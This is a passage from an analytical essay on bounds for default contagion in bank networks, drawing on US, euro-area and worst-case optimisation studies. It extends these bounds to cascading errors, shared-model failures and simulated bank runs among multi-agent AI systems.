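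The reply is therefore convincing for banks close to a capital requirement or a margin call, but weak for banks that can wait. The Basel Committee's figure is good evidence that mark-downs were large, but it doesn't show how many failures they caused. This makes DebtRank with zero recovery more useful for warning which networks could become unstable than for estimating what a crisis would cost.

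## The bounds applied to bank data and to worst-case shocks

Duarte and Jones calculated the bound on the US financial system's expected losses for each quarter from 2002 to 2016. Their network consists of bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), broker-dealers, insurers, property investment trusts and other lenders such as credit unions. It excludes households, governments, non-financial firms and all foreign institutions.

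### From accounts to a bound

Bank holding companies send the Federal Reserve a detailed balance sheet every quarter. Duarte and Jones classified each line as inside or outside the network, and split unclear lines evenly between the two. They counted government-insured deposits as debts owed outside the network and uninsured domestic deposits as debts owed within it. They admit that the second choice is unrealistic for most banks, since firms and households also hold uninsured deposits.

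This probably overstates connectivity. At the end of 2016, bank holding companies owed 48 percent of their liabilities to members of the network, but only 23 percent of their assets were claims on members. Every debt inside the network is also another member's asset, so the members that weren't bank holding companies, which are much smaller as a group, would have had to hold the difference. Yet when Duarte and Jones counted only a fifth of uninsured deposits as debts inside the network, the bound changed little. One likely reason is that from 2009 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had the highest connectivity, and they relied less on deposits than ordinary banks did.

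The default probabilities come from the rating company Moody's, which uses each listed firm's share price, its debts and the record of past defaults to estimate its chance of defaulting within a year. Moody's counts a government rescue as a default if the firm would otherwise have failed, which suits a model without rescues. Its estimates cover default from any cause, but the theorem needs only the chance that a firm's own losses ruin it, so the estimates are somewhat too high. This makes the bound looser but still valid. For groups without detailed balance sheets, Duarte and Jones applied the average for listed firms to the whole group.

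The estimate of β+, the largest connectivity, covers only the 20 largest bank holding companies, although the theorem requires the highest value at any institution. In the early years that was often Investors Financial Services, a small firm that worked for asset managers and had a β above 0.95. Including it would have raised the connectivity multiplier, 1/(1 − β+), above 20, and one small firm would have determined the result for the whole country.

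Leaving it out means that the published figure is not strictly an upper limit, but the equation for node depth suggests that the error is small. Suppose one small firm has a β of 0.96, every other institution has a β of at most b, and none of them owes the small firm more than a fraction f of its debts. If U is the greatest depth among the others, the small firm's depth is at most 1 + 0.96U. Putting this into the equation for the others gives

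U ≤ (1 + f) / (1 − b)

If b is two thirds and f is 5 percent, the other firms' depth is at most 3.15, compared with 3 if we ignore the small firm. The small firm's own depth is at most about 4, far below the 25 we would get from its β alone.

### The American estimates

Multiplying the average default probability by the connectivity multiplier gave Duarte and Jones these values:

| Period | Limit on extra expected loss |
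|---|---|
| 2002 to 2007 | Close to zero |
| Last quarter of 2008 | 11.4% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 25% |
| Second quarter of 2009 | 23% |
| Third quarter of 2009 | 18.6% |
| Last quarter of 2009 | 12.5% |
| 2010 to 2012 | Mostly 5% to 10% |
| 2015 | Back to the level before the crisis |

Before 2008, default probabilities were so low that the multiplier hardly mattered. The multiplier fell by about 10 percent over six years during that period. In 2008 alone it fell by about as much again, while default probabilities rose sharply. In early 2009, both the multiplier and default probabilities rose.

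Duarte and Jones conclude, contrary to some accounts, that the network did not become more fragile before the crisis, but their conclusion applies only to losses from default. Duarte and Eisenbach's index of vulnerability to fire sales tripled between 2004 and 2008, while the bound on default losses barely moved. Default probabilities based partly on share prices also tend to be low when investors are calm. Moody's later raised its estimates for those years to reflect defaults during the crisis, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

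Part of the jump in 2009 comes from a change in the sample. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were already part of the financial system, but they became bank holding companies only during the crisis. They then joined the group from which Duarte and Jones choose β+, and one or the other had the highest value from then on. Choosing β+ only from companies that had reported throughout had a noticeable but modest effect.

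The peak is about 14 times the 1.75 percent that Glasserman and Young calculated for large European banks. Their figure assumed a default probability of 1 percent and a β+ of 0.43. An average default probability of 8.3 percent and a β+ of two thirds, for example, would give 25 percent. Default probability would then account for a factor of 8.3 and the multiplier for a factor of 1.7. Duarte and Jones likewise name default probabilities as the main reason for the gap. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, since one describes a crisis and the other assumes that default is rare. The American network also includes non-banks, so it contains more of each bank's debts.

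With the same two illustrative values, the tighter formula derived earlier, which multiplies the extra loss by β+, would lower the peak to about 17 percent. Bankruptcy costs raise the peak. Duarte and Jones tried cost factors, γ, of up to 0.3, but their formula, like Glasserman and Young's, omits a factor of 1 + γ. At γ = 0.3, their formula gives 63 percent in our example, and restoring the factor raises this to 81 percent.

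### What a high limit leaves open

A limit near zero rules out large extra write-downs from defaults, on average and within the model. A limit of 25 percent is much less informative, because the true figure could be anything from zero to 25 percent. If failing firms had borrowed mainly from lenders with plenty of net worth, few losses would have passed on to those lenders' creditors.

Liberty Street Economics' *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019) illustrates this range for the third quarter of 2008. Duarte, Jones and Ruela found the patterns of debts with the largest and smallest expected spillovers among all those consistent with the accounts of some of the largest firms. Expected spillovers were about ten times larger in the worst pattern than in the best. In the worst pattern, AIG, JPMorgan Chase and especially Lehman Brothers had large exposures to Citibank.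 The post put the peak for the whole system at 40 percent, which the revised paper lowered to 25 percent four months later.

The table tests individual banks on the same data, using Duarte and Jones's figures for the end of 2016. The last column, calculated from Glasserman and Young's Proposition 1, gives the smallest loss at each bank that could cause the failure of whichever of the other three had the least net worth.

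| Bank | Outside assets ($ billion) | Net worth ($ billion) | Contagion index ($ billion) | Loss needed to topple another, share of outside assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1,683 | 254 | 768 | 37% |
| Bank of America | 1,727 | 267 | 733 | 39% |
| Wells Fargo | 1,601 | 201 | 624 | 44% |
| Citigroup | 1,298 | 226 | 519 | 49% |

Each contagion index, the largest shortfall a bank can pass on, exceeds the net worth of every other bank in the table. Duarte and Jones therefore cannot rule out that one of these banks could bring down another. But each index is smaller than every bank's outside assets, so under the theorem's assumptions a bank is more likely to fail from its own losses. The last column shows how remote the danger was. JPMorgan Chase would have had to lose at least $628 billion to topple Wells Fargo, even if it owed all its inside debts to Wells Fargo. (The paper prints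 the index as wβλ, but its figures fit wβ(λ − 1).)

### The objection from conservation

One objection to these estimates is that their model conserves losses, so it is unclear what the network could have amplified by 25 percent.

Duarte and Jones estimate a limit on write-downs, not on the final loss, so the objection is right if we take the result to mean that shareholders and outside creditors might lose 25 percent more because of the network. The paper's phrase "amplify initial losses" suggests that reading.

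The estimate measures only how much extra damage to balance sheets could occur as losses pass from one defaulter to the next.

### Payments on credit default swaps

For some markets the theorem gives no useful limit, and researchers have to study the links themselves. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower's default. When default becomes more likely, the swap gains value for the buyer, and the seller usually has to pay cash to cover the change, often within a day. *Contagion in derivatives markets* (Paddrik, Rajan and Young, 2020) studies how shortfalls in these payments can spread.

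Suppose a dealer has sold protection to one fund and bought the same protection from another. After a shock, it owes the first fund 10 and expects 10 from the second, so its position is balanced. If the second fund can pay only 6 and the dealer has 1 in spare cash, the dealer pays 7 and falls 3 short. The dealer may own valuable long-term assets, but it can't turn them into cash the same day.

The shock here creates new debts between members, whereas in Glasserman and Young's model it reduces the value of assets outside the network. The day's payments go only to other parties to the swaps. If the network includes all of these parties, β is 1, no outside creditor absorbs part of a shortfall, and the limit 1/(1 − β+) is infinite. Each firm's available cash and collateral stop the losses, so an analyst needs to know those amounts and who owes whom.

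### Euro-area banks in 2024

Supervisors can sometimes observe links between banks directly. The IMF working paper *Risk Propagation in the European Banking System* (Valderrama and Varghese, 2026) uses confidential reports of large exposures at 72 euro-area banking groups in June 2024. These groups held about 90 percent of the area's banking assets and had 377 large exposures to one another.

The simulation made each bank fail in turn. Its lenders lost everything they had lent it except what collateral or guarantees covered. Banks that had borrowed from it had to replace the money at once, first from their liquid assets and then by selling other assets at half price. A bank failed if it ran out of cash or if its capital fell below the regulatory minimum, which happens well before its net worth is gone.

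Despite these harsh assumptions, no bank's failure caused another. The worst failure cost the other banks 2.5 percent of their capital, and the ten worst cost them 1.3 percent on average. A similar earlier study of 2017 data found an average of 2.5 percent.

Valderrama and Varghese then weakened the banks before simulating the same failures. In one scenario, each bank first lost its exposures to its five largest non-bank financial counterparties, such as investment funds. The other added market stress, which cut the value of liquid assets by 10 percent and made half of the protection from collateral and guarantees fail.

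| | Banks as they were | After non-bank losses | With market stress as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital lost in the worst failure | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Average for the ten worst failures | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Further defaults after the worst failure | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Further defaults, total for the ten worst | 0 | 3 | 11 |

The non-bank losses were much larger than the contagion that followed. They averaged €1.8 billion per bank, or 11 percent of its capital, and the percentages in the table don't include them. Part of the increase in the second column may come from how the percentages are calculated. If Valderrama and Varghese divide by the capital that remains after the non-bank losses, an unchanged loss in euros becomes an eighth larger as a percentage. That would be enough to explain the increases for failures that caused no further defaults, such as the one from 1.8 to 2.0 percent.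 The further defaults are better evidence that the weaker banks were more prone to contagion.

The largest international banks caused the biggest losses when they failed but were fairly resilient to other banks' failures. Banks that mainly made loans, and those that combined lending with other services, were more vulnerable.

All the contagion came from unpaid loans, and no bank ran out of cash. Valderrama and Varghese advise caution about this result because euro-area banks had unusually plentiful cash in 2024, partly due to central bank policy during and after the pandemic. The data also leave out money that non-banks had lent to banks and might withdraw in a crisis. Because the study also omits higher borrowing costs and losses on banks' securities, Valderrama and Varghese regard their estimates as probably a lower limit. Duarte and Jones's figure, by contrast, could be far too high but,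 within its model, not much too low.

### Searching for the worst shock

The IMF simulations cover failures that the researchers chose in advance. Another approach, robust optimisation, sets only a maximum shock size and searches for the most damaging shock within that limit. It requires no probabilities, so heavy tails and correlated losses cannot invalidate the result.

Calafiore and colleagues apply this to banks that owe one another money and hold some of the same assets. A shock is a set of price changes, and they limit its size in two ways. The first limit applies to each price separately, so a limit of 10 allows every price to fall by 10 at once. The second applies to the total change across all prices, so a limit of 10 allows one price to fall by 10 or two prices to fall by 5 each. Banks must pay outside creditors before other banks, and the loss is the total that banks fail to pay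 one another.

Plotting the largest possible loss against the size of the shock gives a worst-case loss curve. It starts flat at zero, since small shocks cause no defaults. If σᵢ is the most that bank i can lose from a shock of size 1, the flat part ends at

r* = min wᵢ / σᵢ

over all banks that owe money to other banks. We can calculate this from each bank's own accounts and asset holdings. If all outside assets were one common asset, r* would be 1/λ for the bank with the highest outside leverage among those that owe money to other banks. In the five-bank network that is the centre, which defaults once the price falls by more than 6.7 percent.

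Beyond r*, the curve is made of straight segments, each steeper than the last. The curve bends when the worst shock makes another bank default, or when a different combination of price changes becomes the most damaging. In test networks of up to 128 banks, the curve had at most 13 bends in this range.

This regular shape is guaranteed only up to a second threshold, the largest shock at which every bank can still pay its outside creditors in full, whichever prices move. Up to that point, linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every relation is a straight line, finds the exact worst case. Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov introduced this use of it in 2025. They estimated the second threshold by combining each bank's worst shock, although no single shock may be the worst for every bank. The new paper calculates the threshold exactly, and in one of its five test networks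 the exact value was 68 percent higher than the old estimate.

### Why the curve can jump

Past the second threshold, a tiny increase in the shock can cause a large increase in the loss. In an example from Calafiore and colleagues, two banks owe each other 1. Each also has outside assets worth 0.6 more than its outside debts, so each has a net worth of 0.6. Only bank 1 holds the asset whose price falls.

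| Bank 1's loss on the asset | Bank 1 pays bank 2 | Bank 2 pays bank 1 | Unpaid debts between the banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Just over 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

At a loss of 1.2, bank 2 receives 0.4 and adds its own 0.6, which is just enough to pay its debt of 1. If the loss is 0.01 larger, bank 1 pays 0.39, so bank 2 can pay only 0.99. Bank 1 then pays 0.38, and bank 2 pays 0.98. No outside creditor absorbs any of the shortfall, so each round cuts both payments by another 0.01 until bank 1 pays nothing.

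A jump like this cannot happen in Glasserman and Young's basic model, where outside creditors bear part of the shortfall in every round.

The jump of 0.8 also matters less than its size suggests. By the time the loss reaches 1.2, the shareholders of both banks have lost everything. When it rises to 1.21, the only further loss to anyone outside the two banks is the 0.01 lost by bank 1's outside creditors. The final loss rises smoothly with the shock, as conservation requires, while unpaid debts between the banks more than double. With bankruptcy costs or nervous lenders, these missed payments could do real damage, but the model includes neither.

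The curve can also flatten past the threshold, because a bank that already pays other banks nothing cannot pay them less. In a six-bank example, the slope fell by 91 percent at the threshold, where one bank stopped paying the others.

### Calculating the worst case

Past the threshold, finding the worst shock requires considering which banks pay nothing. With n banks there are 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to try in a large network. Calafiore and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper limits on the worst-case loss. The loss from any particular allowed shock is a lower limit, since the worst case must be at least as bad. For an upper limit, they guess which banks pay nothing and calculate how much the others can pay under every allowed shock. A wrong guess can only overstate the loss, because the true clearing payments are the largest the banks can make.

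A single guess has to work for every shock, which can make the upper limit loose. In a network of 25 banks, at twice the threshold, the lower and upper limits on unpaid debts were 10.5 and 16.8 percent of all debts between banks. Dividing the possible shocks into 61 groups and making separate guesses for each lowered the upper limit to 10.5 percent, matching the lower limit. The same method found the worst case for a network of 353 banks at three times the threshold, where 8.2 percent of the debts went unpaid. Calculating that upper limit took about 21 seconds.

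All of these networks are artificial, so the percentages illustrate the method rather than describe real banks. They also don't show how likely the worst shock is. In an eight-bank network, Calafiore and colleagues drew 100 random shocks at 1.2 times the threshold, and only one left any bank unable to pay its outside creditors. At twice the threshold, 28 did.

### The information each method needs

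The methods differ mainly in whether they need probabilities or data on individual debts.

| Method | Individual debts | Probabilities | Other data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on expected losses | No | Chance of direct default, and an assumption about tails | Outside assets, β+ | Upper limit on average write-downs |
| Limit for any single shock, 1/(1 − β+) | No | No | β+ | Upper limit on the write-down ratio |
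| Proposition 1 | No | No | Net worth and β | Smallest shock that could topple a group |
| Simulated failures, as in the IMF study | Yes | No | Capital, liquid assets, collateral | Losses from each chosen failure |
| Worst-case loss curve | Yes, except for r* | No | Holdings of each asset, size of the shock | Largest unpaid debts between banks |

A regulator without data on individual debts has to choose between a bound on the average, which depends on probabilities, and a worst-case bound that is often too high to be useful. With a β+ of two thirds, as in the American example, the bound for a single shock allows the network to triple write-downs, while the bound on the average was 25 percent at the peak of the crisis.

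Data on individual debts give much more precise answers, but only for the date regulators collected them. Banks can change whom they borrow from within days, often because they fear a crisis. β and net worth usually change more slowly. Bounds that hold for any pattern of debts therefore remain useful even to a regulator with the full data. The regulator could use the worst-case curve to find the banks that matter most today, and the simpler bounds to check how much worse losses could become if the links changed.

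## Which conditions of the bound hold for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions with little human supervision. When agents depend on one another, one agent's failure can cause others to fail, much as one default can cause another. How far Glasserman and Young's results apply depends on whether the agents pass on debts or only information.

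### Agents that hold money

When AI agents borrow, lend and trade for banks, funds and households, the debts belong to the agents' owners, and the clearing equation is the same whether a person or a program agreed to them. Conservation, the limit on node depth and the theorem on expected losses therefore apply directly, with each owner treated as one institution.

Agents can still change the numbers that go into the bound. If an agent borrowed 150 from outsiders to double the outside assets of the centre in the five-bank network, the centre's outside leverage would rise from 15 to 30. A loss of 3.3 percent of those assets, rather than 6.7 percent, would then use up its net worth. Its contagion index would stay at 40, because it would owe the other banks no more than before.

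The conditions that break the bound also apply to AI agents. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) places agents in simulated markets where each agent's actions change prices and the cash available to the others. It starts from the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day. Each withdrawal was understandable, but together they forced the bank to sell assets faster. The theorem on expected losses leaves out withdrawals and forced sales.

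*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) focuses on agents that behave alike because they use similar models. The shared part of their behaviour does not average out as the number of agents grows. Glasserman and Young's bound allows for losses that arrive together, so similar behaviour alone does not break it. But if all the agents sell the same asset, they lower its price, and the bound no longer limits the initial loss.

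### Divided losses and copied errors

Many AI agents pass on messages, code or decisions instead of debts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, is the most detailed attempt to apply the theory of systemic risk to these agents. All its numbers are illustrative.

The main difference from finance is that creditors divide a debtor's shortfall between them, so the shares passed on within the network add up to at most 1. But an agent that puts a wrong figure in a shared file passes the whole error to everyone who reads it. A customer who reads the file does not reduce the error that reaches the other agents.

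In the error model of *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each link between two agents passes on a false claim with some probability, and adding recipients doesn't reduce that probability for the others.

Losses are also no longer conserved when agents copy errors. If ten agents send the same wrong figure to ten customers, all ten may lose money, so the final loss can grow, whereas in the clearing model only the total of write-downs can. Counting every repeated error can still overstate the harm, because ten agents that contribute to one answer for one customer may produce only one harmful result.

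An agent's own stake also does not limit the harm it can cause. A bank can lose no more than its outside assets, and its creditors can lose no more than it owes them. But an agent that writes code may have permission to delete a database worth far more than its task. Nagaraj and Lee use the term "reach" for the harm an agent can cause.

They also argue that agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank's net worth can absorb any kind of financial loss because both are sums of money, and later profits can replenish it. Harms such as a leaked medical record and a failed payment have no common unit, and no reserve can undo an irreversible action. The argument is weaker for reversible errors, since spare time for checking can absorb those until it runs out. A bank's net worth covers losses and also keeps them from spreading, but money set aside to compensate victims doesn't stop an agent's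 error from spreading.

Agents' lack of a cushion matters because the losses that net worth absorbs were the main reason the bound for European banks was low. A similar percentage for agents would have to count all the errors that agents catch themselves, which do little harm.

The table compares the quantities in the theorem with their nearest counterparts. Entries marked "Inference" are analogies drawn from the two kinds of model, not published results.

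| In the theorem | For agents that pass on work | Match | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to outside assets | Error from outside, such as a false document | Partial: no limit set by the agent's stake | Inference |
| Net worth | Spare capacity to catch and correct errors | Partial if harm is reversible, otherwise missing | Nagaraj and Lee |
| Share of debts owed to each creditor | Probability that each recipient accepts an error | Partial: can add up to more than 1 | Xie and colleagues |
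| Largest connectivity, β+ | Largest average number of further failures per failure, r | Partial: can exceed 1 | Inference |
| Node depth | Average number of failures that one failure leads to, including itself | Same series | Nagaraj and Lee |

### The bound that remains

Part of the argument about node depth still works. Suppose n₀ agents fail at the start, and each failure directly causes at most r further failures on average, whatever has happened before. The next wave then contains at most rn₀ failures on average, the one after that at most r²n₀, and so on. If r is below 1,

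expected failures ≤ n₀(1 + r + r² + …) = n₀ / (1 − r)

If two agents pass the same error to a third, the third fails only once, so the true number is lower. The formula is the limit on node depth with β+ replaced by r, which, unlike β+, can exceed 1.

Suppose each agent sends its output to ten others, and each recipient accepts an error with probability 0.15. Then r is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and the formula gives no bound. If checks halve the probability, r falls to 0.75 and expected failures are at most four times the initial number. Halving the number of recipients has the same effect.

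| Recipients | Probability of accepting an error | r | Limit on expected failures, as a multiple of initial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |

The factor of 4 is an average. With ten recipients and a probability of 0.075, nobody accepts the error in 46 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the average can reach 6.5 failures, including the first. For banks, by contrast, the limit on node depth holds for every shock.

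The probability of acceptance must also cover the whole time an error circulates. In Xie and colleagues' model, agents that hold a false claim repeat it every round until they correct it. An error starts to spread if the probability of acceptance per round times the spectral radius of the network exceeds the rate of correction. If each agent writes to ten others, the spectral radius is 10. If agents also accept an error with a probability of 2 percent per round and correct 10 percent of their errors per round, each error circulates for ten rounds on average and r is about 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2, so the error spreads. The correction rates that best fitted their experiments were 2.5 percent or less.

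Even when r is above 1, a cascade may be short if the work has a fixed end. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) models workflows that stop after a set number of steps. The researchers run each task with and without an inserted error, measure how much each agent's input and output change, and combine these responses along the workflow. Repeated rounds count as separate steps, so the series has a last term and does not require r < 1. With r at 1.5 and three handovers, one failure leads to at most 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375, or about 8.1, failures on average. The condition on r matters most for agents that run continuously and keep reading one another's output.

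### Large outbreaks

Nagaraj and Lee calculate what happens above the threshold in a large fleet, their word for a group of agents that work side by side. They link agents at random, make one fail, and let the failure cross each link with a fixed probability. Here r is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability. Below 1, the outbreak reaches a negligible fraction of a large fleet. Above 1, it may reach a fraction S, given by

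S = 1 − exp(−rS)

This is a percolation threshold. In the example with r = 1.5, S is 58 percent, so a single failure has a 58 percent chance of starting a large outbreak, which then reaches 58 percent of the agents.

An operator can limit outbreaks by dividing the fleet into m groups with no links between them. Nagaraj and Lee show that a single failure then reaches at most S/m of the fleet. At r = 2, S is 80 percent, so four groups reduce the largest outbreak to 20 percent of the fleet. This assumes that agents keep the same number of links within their smaller groups. If the operator instead deletes the links between four equal groups without replacing them, r falls from 2 to about 0.5, and a large outbreak is no longer possible. In either case, an error that enters all four groups at once can spread in each of them.

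Links between agents are also easy to overlook. A technical fault can spread through any passwords or tools that agents share, but agents can also persuade one another in ordinary messages. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures through shared tools and 0.4 through messages, r is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. An operator who checked only the tools would think the fleet was safe. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then pass on the fault through its tools. If it can't, an outbreak is possible only when the larger figure exceeds 1, and here it is 0.8.

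Another model in the monograph allows agents to fail repeatedly. Each harmful event temporarily raises the rate of harmful events at other agents, so the cascade is self-exciting. A matrix Γ records how many further events each event directly causes, on average, at every agent. Harmful events settle at a finite average rate only if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The proof adds up successive generations of events:

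I + Γ + Γ² + … = (I − Γ)⁻¹

If an event at any agent causes at most r further events in total, this series gives the same limit of 1/(1 − r). In a fleet where every agent affects all the others equally, the average rate of events is exactly 1/(1 − r) times the rate at which events would start on their own.

### Common failure and spreading failure

A flaw in a model that many agents share can cause enormous harm without amplification. Suppose a faulty update makes 60 of 100 agents fail on the same day, and their errors then cause 6 others to fail. Without links between the agents, 60 would still have failed. The amplification ratio is 66/60 = 1.1, although the update has disabled most of the fleet. The American savings and loan institutions failed together for a similar reason.

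*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for agents within one organisation. It separates cascading failures, in which agents pass on and reinforce errors, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error given to all agents did far more damage than the same error given to one.

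Adding more agents does not dilute a common failure. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a fleet in which each agent has its own independent losses, with an average of μ, and loses a further M if a common shock occurs. The shock has a probability of p, which is at most 5 percent. They look at the average loss per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases. As the fleet grows, this approaches

pM / 0.05 + μ

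With p at 3 percent, M at 1 and μ at 0.15, the limit for the average loss in the worst cases is 0.75, although the expected loss is only 0.18. This limit is a common-exposure floor, which adding agents cannot lower. Without the common shock, the average loss in the worst cases would fall towards 0.15. The theorem assumes that the common shock exists, so it doesn't show how often a shared model will produce one.

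The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other, because agents with the same model may miss the same errors. Suppose each agent has ten recipients, which accept ordinary errors with probability 0.05. For one error in ten, the shared model has a blind spot and the probability is 0.5. An error in the blind spot is just as hard for the next recipient to detect, so its r is 5 and no limit applies. Averaging over all errors hides this, because the average probability is 0.095, which gives an r of 0.95 and a limit of 20. An operator therefore needs to estimate r separately for the errors that are hardest to detect.

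Using different AI models helps with blind spots but may not be enough. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical models, each agent adds a fraction d of the other agents' average loss to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average loss by 1/(1 − d), so a d of 0.5 doubles it. If the average loss before deference, μ, is 0.15, increasing d from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the resulting average loss from 0.17 to 0.38, even if no two agents use the same AI model. Such an increase could happen if agents defer to one another more under stress, but Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

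The balance between failures from a common cause and failures that spread between agents depends on the work the agents do. In the monograph's hypothetical hospital, agents that sort patients by urgency have little influence on one another, so the main danger is an update that impairs all of them. Agents that write and deploy software can also spread faults through shared passwords and code. Telling the two processes apart would require more than data on total losses. It would take an experiment, such as changing which agents may write to each other.

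### The breaking conditions, one by one

Each mechanism that weakens the financial bound has a possible counterpart among agents:

| In finance | Among agents | Match | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy costs | Cost of undoing work built on an error | Partial | Inference |
| Large shock to one institution | Failure of a coordinating agent | Partial | Xie and colleagues |
| Shock to many institutions at once | Failure of a common tool | Exact as a common shock | Nagaraj and Lee |
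| Fire sale | Agents selling the same asset | Exact | *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* |
| Fire sale | Agents crowding a shared service | Partial | Inference |
| Shortage of cash | Too little human review | Partial | Nagaraj and Lee |
| Loss of confidence | Agents that stop trusting each other | Missing | Inference |

**Undoing work.** Suppose each failure does harm of 1, and undoing the work that followed from it adds another 0.5. With r at 0.75, total harm is at most 6 for each initial failure, instead of 4. Repairing an agent's work doesn't by itself make other agents fail, so it doesn't raise r. In a financial network, bankruptcy costs also reduce what creditors receive, which increases the losses passed on in each round. If β+ were 0.75, a bankruptcy cost factor of 0.5 would raise the factor for each round to 1.125 and remove the bound.

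An error does more harm the later it is corrected, since other agents keep building on it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at step 6 came after about four times as many contaminated rounds as one at step 2. Some actions can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee prove that reviewing irreversible actions doesn't reduce the harm, but this follows from their assumption that review comes too late to stop the actions. A person who must approve a deletion before it happens can still prevent it, which the monograph counts as prevention, not review.

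Suppose a coordinator instructs ten workers, each of which accepts an error from it with probability 0.9. Workers report only to the coordinator, which accepts their errors with probability 0.05. An error that starts with the coordinator leads to 10 failures on average, including the coordinator's own, while one that starts with a worker leads to about 1.5. The largest r is 9, so the simple formula gives no bound, even though errors from most starting points spread little. Xie and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two systems with this structure.

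This resembles a large shock to the bank at the centre of a network, except that one wrong instruction from the coordinator may be enough to cause widespread failure. A shared tool is different because it doesn't have to receive errors from the agents. If a search service returns false results to all ten workers, they suffer a common shock, which counts as part of the initial loss.

**Crowding.** Agents that trade can cause an ordinary fire sale. Agents that use the same online service can also make things worse for one another, even though they own nothing that loses value. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and agents make 1,100 new ones every minute. If they retry the 100 that fail a minute later, the service receives 1,200 and 200 fail. A minute after that, 300 fail. Unlike in a fire sale, agents that don't need the service lose nothing, and the service can recover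 once the others wait longer before retrying.

Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of failures at once, much as a bank's cash can cover only limited losses. Suppose they keep r at 0.75 as long as no more than 100 failures occur in a day. With 25 initial failures, the expected total is at most 100, so even an average day may use all their time. Further errors then go unchecked, r returns to 1.5, and the bound no longer holds when failures are most numerous.

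Nagaraj and Lee model this shortage by adapting an index that compares banks' liquid assets with the money creditors could withdraw. For agents, the index subtracts the harm that controls can stop from the harm agents could do. In their example, potential harm is 0.3 in calm conditions and controls can stop 1.5. Under stress, potential harm rises to 2.2 and overloaded controls can stop only 0.6. But operators can pause the agents until the reviewers catch up, which banks usually can't do because a bank that stops paying its debts is in default.

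**Trust.** A lender that marks down a borrower's debt loses net worth, but an agent that stops trusting another has no such loss to pass on. It also accepts fewer of the other's errors, so r falls. However, it rejects more correct work too, and may redo that work itself or send more of it to human reviewers. If the reviewers are already overloaded, this could let errors elsewhere go unchecked.

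## Experiments on AI agents that fail together

To measure an amplification ratio for AI agents, researchers would have to trigger the same failure in a connected group and an unconnected one, then compare the total harm. The 2026 experiments do parts of this. Some introduce an error and count how many agents repeat it, while others compare a group with a single agent that does the whole job.

### Runs among financial agents

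*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* tests seven models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in FRAIL, a simulation of three financial games. In the first, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. In the second, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. In the third, 15 backers must pledge 14 units between them before a project can launch. All the agents in a run used the same model, and each model played each version of a game five times.

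The bank starts solvent and suffers no outside loss. It has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. A depositor gets 1 per unit for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying if the bank survives. On these figures, the bank stays solvent until depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of their 15 units. If it fails at that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 per unit. A depositor should therefore stay only if it thinks the bank will probably survive.

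The agents could not communicate, and they saw the bank's accounts one round late. The bank failed in 77 percent of runs. It always failed with four of the seven models and never with DeepSeek. The researchers then tried three ways for agents to promise not to withdraw, which the simulation enforced. These are the failure rates, each from 35 runs:

| Arrangement | Bank fails | Borrower defaults | Project never launches |
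|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Bank, borrower or founder pays for promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Bank, borrower or founder asks for unpaid promises | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Participants form their own coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Paying for promises worked less well in the first two games, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's or borrower's debts. Runs with larger early promises succeeded more often. When agents had committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. But all three arrangements also gave agents more up-to-date information, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the promises from that of the information.

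FRAIL tests bank runs and has no comparison group of unconnected agents. Even with one, an amplification ratio would be meaningless because the initial loss is zero, and no bound that multiplies an initial loss can cover such a case. If every depositor stayed, the bank and its depositors would end with 18.2 units between them. Without promises, they lost an average of about 3.3 of those units, or 18 percent.

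The failure rates are a poor guide to real markets because the researchers chose settings in which failure was likely without coordination, and the prompt warned depositors that heavy withdrawals might indicate higher risk. But the bank also failed in 17 of 20 runs with more cash and higher returns, so the result did not depend on one narrow setting.

### Agents that act alike

Agents can also fail together because they react in the same way to the same information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests this. Seven models traded an asset in 64 scenarios, which varied recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained, then correlated the remainder for each pair of models.

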